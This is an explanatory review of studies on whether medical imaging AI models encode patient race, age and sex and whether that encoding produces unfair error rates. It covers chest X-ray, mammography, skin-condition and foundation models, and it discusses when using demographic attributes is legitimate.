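These networks learned to predict race because the researchers trained them to. Gichoya and colleagues also conclude that models trained to detect disease appear to use race to produce different outcomes for different groups. They infer this from earlier reports of racial gaps in accuracy, but they did not test whether recognizing race causes those gaps.

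### Encoding without use

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) argues that a disease model may encode race without using it, because two tasks can share hidden units and combine them with different weights. Similarly, the |x| network's hidden units encode both the size and the sign of x, although the network outputs only the size.

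They trained a DenseNet-121 network to detect 14 conditions in two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from Boston. They focused their analysis on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and "no finding", the label for an X-ray without signs of disease. They examined the network in four ways.

#### Transfer learning

The transfer-learning test amounts to a linear probe for race. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each group from the other two in CheXpert.

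| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, so a score near 0.8 is not evidence that a disease model has learned to recognise race. But the readout may still use a feature that was available before training, as Hermann and Lampinen's networks did with colour.

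#### Resampling

The researchers set one decision threshold for all patients. At that threshold, the network gave the label "no finding" to 20% of the X-rays that did show a finding, an error that can delay treatment. Among Black patients, this false positive rate was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR.

Black patients in these collections were also younger on average and had different rates of disease, so the researchers redrew the test sets to balance race, age and disease. The false positive rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%, which suggests that most of the gap came from the mix of patients. When the researchers trained on one collection and tested on the other, the original gaps were the same, which also points to the mix of patients.

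A gap remained for effusion in the balanced CheXpert test set, where the network detected 72% of effusions in Black patients, compared with 78% in White and 80% in Asian patients. The network also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients, so part of the gap reflects where the threshold falls, but its AUC was slightly lower for them as well.

A gap that resampling explains can still cause harm. If the network misses disease more often in younger patients, a hospital whose Black patients are younger will miss more disease among them.

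#### Multitask learning

Next, the researchers trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. They reasoned that if race helped to detect disease, encoding it more strongly should change how well the network detects disease. The AUC for disease hardly changed. This might be because the original network was already using race, but the researchers reply that its encoding of race was far from complete, since the multitask network predicted race with an AUC about 0.17 higher than the probe on the original network did.

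AUC can stay stable while error rates change for different groups of patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the share of effusions detected in Black patients fell from 79% in the original network to 74% in the multitask one, while the share in White patients rose from 84% to 86%. The gap grew from 5 to 12 percentage points in the multitask network, which encoded race more strongly. This gives some reason to suspect that race affects the output, although the change in CheXpert was much smaller and a comparison of two networks could reflect chance differences in training.

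#### Feature inspection

Finally, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. In the disease model, the first direction separated X-rays with and without disease, and race and sex showed no obvious pattern. In the multitask model, variation mainly reflected sex along the first direction, disease along the second, and race along the third and fourth.

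Glocker and colleagues take this as a sign that the features for disease and race are largely unrelated. However, the method always produces perpendicular directions, and a readout can combine several of them, as the bird classifier did with bird and background. The outputs are more informative than these directions, and the effusion scores of Black and White patients still differed significantly in the balanced test set. The researchers conclude that they found no strong evidence that the model uses race, and warn that their plots could miss weak associations.

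### Breast density

The case against a racial shortcut is stronger in mammography. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to sort mammograms into four categories of breast density. They trained one network only on images of Black women, another only on images of White women, and a third on both. Race could not become a shortcut for the first two networks because it did not vary in their training data, just as tense could not in Ravichander and colleagues' experiment.

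| Training data | Race probe (AUC) | Density accuracy, Black women | White women | Asian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.81 | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| White women | 0.83 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| Both | 0.79 | 81.9% | 83.0% | 82.2% |

A network trained to predict race reached an AUC of 0.95. The density network trained on both groups encoded race no more strongly than the other two, so racial variation in the training data did not strengthen the encoding. In Gichoya and colleagues' study, breast density alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.54, so the difference in density between the groups explains little of the probe's success.

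Density estimates were similarly accurate for all three groups, including Asian women, whom the researchers had left out of training. This makes a harmful racial shortcut unlikely but doesn't rule one out, because a network could be equally accurate for two groups while overestimating density in one and underestimating it in the other.

### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

A probe measures how strongly a trained network encodes a patient attribute. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead vary the strength of that encoding during training and check whether the model's unfairness changes with it.

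A linear probe on the last hidden layer of a network trained to detect effusion in chest X-rays predicted patients' ages with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the mean age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age gave 6.4. Age was therefore only weakly decodable from the effusion network, with the probe achieving about a quarter of the age-trained network's improvement over guessing.

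The test then works as follows:

1. Add a second readout that predicts age from the same hidden layers.
2. Train the shared weights θ on both tasks, with a factor λ that controls the influence of the age task: θ ← θ − η(∇L_disease + λ∇L_age). Here ∇L is the gradient of each task's loss and η is the step size. A positive λ strengthens the encoding of age, a negative λ weakens it, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary disease model.
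3. Repeat this for 25 values of λ, with five training runs each. Freeze each network and fit a new linear probe for age. Check that the errors cover most of the range between 6.4 and 13.6 years.
4. Measure each network's unfairness. Among patients with effusion, fit a logistic curve to show how the chance of a positive prediction changes with age. Do the same for patients without effusion, and average the sizes of the two slopes.
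5. Leave out networks with a disease AUC below 0.8, and calculate the rank correlation between the probe's error and unfairness. A negative correlation means that networks that encode age more strongly tend to be less fair, which indicates a shortcut.

The original networks had unfairness scores between 0.01 and 0.02. These scores correspond to a change of 11% to 22% in the odds of a positive prediction per decade of age, which Brown and colleagues describe as a performance difference. A 22% rise in the odds would increase a detection rate from 80% to 83%.

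To check the method, they removed some of the training examples to make the link between age and effusion stronger or weaker.

| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.12 (not significant) |

The test found a strong shortcut where the researchers had encouraged one and none where they had removed the association. They also compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Average unfairness was 0.0016 after training on balanced data and 0.0384, 24 times as high, after training on biased data. A probe's score alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a network is unfair.

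#### Race and acne

The same test did find a racial shortcut in networks that detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in CheXpert. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, with a correlation of 0.47. (The correlation is positive here because a higher AUC for race means stronger encoding, whereas a higher error for age means weaker encoding.) Some of the fairer networks detected cardiomegaly as well as the original network did. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that networks used race in the same collection, but they concentrated on other labels, so the two results are compatible.

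Brown and colleagues also tested a model that identifies skin conditions. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients. The model encoded age strongly and was much less likely to detect acne in older people, but the correlation between encoding and unfairness was −0.18 and not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main cause of this gap, and suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that the labels may be less reliable. The evidence is weak because this correlation is close to the −0.22 that they count as a shortcut in the original effusion data.

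Suppressing age with a negative λ may also suppress signs of disease that are correlated with age, much as erasing the background damaged the bird classifier's encoding of the bird. The test's results apply to a way of training networks on certain data, so they cannot establish how one trained network reaches its answers.

### Stronger encoding and larger gaps

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for the same relationship on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, using four disease labels, four patient attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race) and six training methods. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in how often a network misses disease. For age, the gap was as large as 30 percentage points.

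Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between encoding strength and gap size was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

Within Brown and colleagues' biased data set, stronger encoding went with greater unfairness, as it did in MIMIC-CXR. They also found that networks with equal encoding can differ greatly in fairness, but in that comparison the networks were trained on different data. The harm from a given amount of encoding seems to depend on how closely the attribute is associated with disease in the training data.

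The correlations don't prove that encoding caused the gaps. The networks differed in settings such as the learning rate, which could have affected both. Brown and colleagues' test is better evidence of causation because they varied the encoding deliberately.

#### Moving to new hospitals

Yang and colleagues found several training methods that reduced the gaps on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, with little loss of accuracy. They then tested the networks on five other collections of X-rays, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate on the Boston X-rays were also more accurate on the others, but networks with smaller gaps in Boston did not reliably have smaller gaps elsewhere. The correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion across age groups, but −0.50 for pneumothorax across groups defined by both sex and race. It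 was negative for five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute.

One network trained on CheXpert wrongly gave the label "no finding" to women and men about equally often in that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but by only 0.8 for men.

A hospital that develops a model usually has no data from the places that will later use it. The researchers therefore compared rules for choosing a network from the original data alone. Among networks with satisfactory accuracy, choosing the one that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. Of the training methods, one that removes demographic information from the hidden layer produced the smallest average gap.

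A likely explanation is that the association between the attribute and disease differs between hospitals. If the hidden layer hardly encodes the attribute, the readout can't easily apply the old association to new patients.

These averages cover 42 combinations of data set, label and attribute. The published p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, are too small to come from 42 cases. They were probably calculated by counting 1,000 statistical resamples as separate observations, so they overstate the certainty. The evidence on race is even more limited, because only one of the five outside data sets, CheXpert, recorded it.

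### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large pretrained network that developers adapt to many tasks, often by fitting a new readout to its frozen hidden layers.

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines a foundation model pretrained on over 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. It compares the model's features with those of the team's earlier CheXpert disease model, along the three main directions of variation that reflected disease. Groups of different sex or race differed significantly in 10 of 12 comparisons for the foundation model and 4 of 12 for the disease model.

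The researchers then trained new readouts on the foundation model's features and tested them on balanced data. They measured performance as the detection rate minus the false positive rate. For effusion, performance was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups, and the gaps were generally larger than in the disease model. Stronger encoding was associated with larger gaps, but the two models also differed in training data, design and overall accuracy, so encoding may not be the cause.

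Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines one such model, CheXzero, which learned from MIMIC-CXR images and their radiology reports, without separate disease labels. To diagnose pneumonia, CheXzero compares the image with the statements "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

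On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero detected several conditions about as well as, or better than, three radiologists. But the rate at which it missed disease differed more between patient groups than the radiologists' rates did on average. On MIMIC-CXR, it wrongly gave the label "no finding" more often to women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40, and especially often to Black women.

A linear probe on 480 images predicted sex with an AUC of 0.92 for women, age with 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and race with 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists did only slightly better than chance on race. This comparison favours the model because the researchers trained the probe on the task but gave the radiologists no practice. The score of 0.78 is no higher than the ImageNet network's score for Black patients in CheXpert, although the test images were different.

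The researchers suggest that the encoding may drive the missed diagnoses, but they did not test this by varying the encoding. Stating the patient's sex, race or age in the text reduced the gaps for "no finding" and lung opacity but not for pneumonia. Training without disease labels had no consistent effect on fairness. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional disease model on MIMIC-CXR but generally larger ones on other datasets.

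### What each side can claim

The evidence that encoding is a warning sign is compatible with the evidence that it does not prove use. Unfairness changed with the encoding of race in the cardiomegaly test, and networks with less encoding were fairer at new hospitals. The evidence against treating encoding as proof of use comes from the ImageNet network and the density models, which encoded race whether or not it had varied in training.

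Both sides recommend measuring error rates for each group of patients. Yang and colleagues (2024) add that hospitals should keep measuring them after they adopt a model, and note that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require testing on outside data before approval.

Such audits depend on accurate labels. If doctors have systematically missed a disease in one group, a model that repeats their mistakes will appear accurate for that group. Glocker and colleagues point out that resampling cannot correct this, and that doing so would require carefully relabeling the images.

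### When full invariance is the wrong goal

Age and sex can carry legitimate medical information. Suppose that 40% of a clinic's older patients and 10% of its younger patients have an effusion, and that a faint shadow is twice as common in X-rays with an effusion as in those without. An older patient with the shadow then has a 57% chance of having an effusion, and a younger patient with the shadow has an 18% chance. If the clinic sees equal numbers of older and younger patients, the best estimate that ignores age is 40% for both, which is too low for the older patient and too high for the younger one.

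Equal error rates are a weaker requirement than full invariance, but they can still leave a model's warnings less reliable for one group than another. Suppose a model detects 80% of effusions in both age groups and raises a false alarm for 20% of the patients without one. Then 73% of the older patients it flags have an effusion, but only 31% of the younger ones do, so a doctor should not treat the two warnings alike. Yang and colleagues found a similar conflict in the 2024 study, where networks with smaller fairness gaps for "no finding" tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched the true rates.

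Using age also disadvantages patients who are unusual for their group. If the clinic treats only patients whose risk exceeds 50%, it will miss every younger patient whose only sign of an effusion is the shadow. Brown and colleagues give the examples of men with breast cancer and people with dark skin who have melanoma. They therefore count the use of an attribute as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, and they let the user decide how much improvement is enough.

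Yang and colleagues propose matching a model's reliance on an attribute to the attribute's true causal effect on the disease. This is easiest to justify for cases such as sex and breast cancer. Race is a harder case because it may affect disease indirectly, for example through income, and the size of that effect can vary between places and over time. Even a legitimate use of age may not transfer to another hospital. Suppose the clinic's model moves to a hospital where 25% of patients in each age group have an effusion, and the shadow is equally informative there. The correct estimate is then 40% for everyone with the shadow, so the adjustment for age that was right at the clinic would cause errors.
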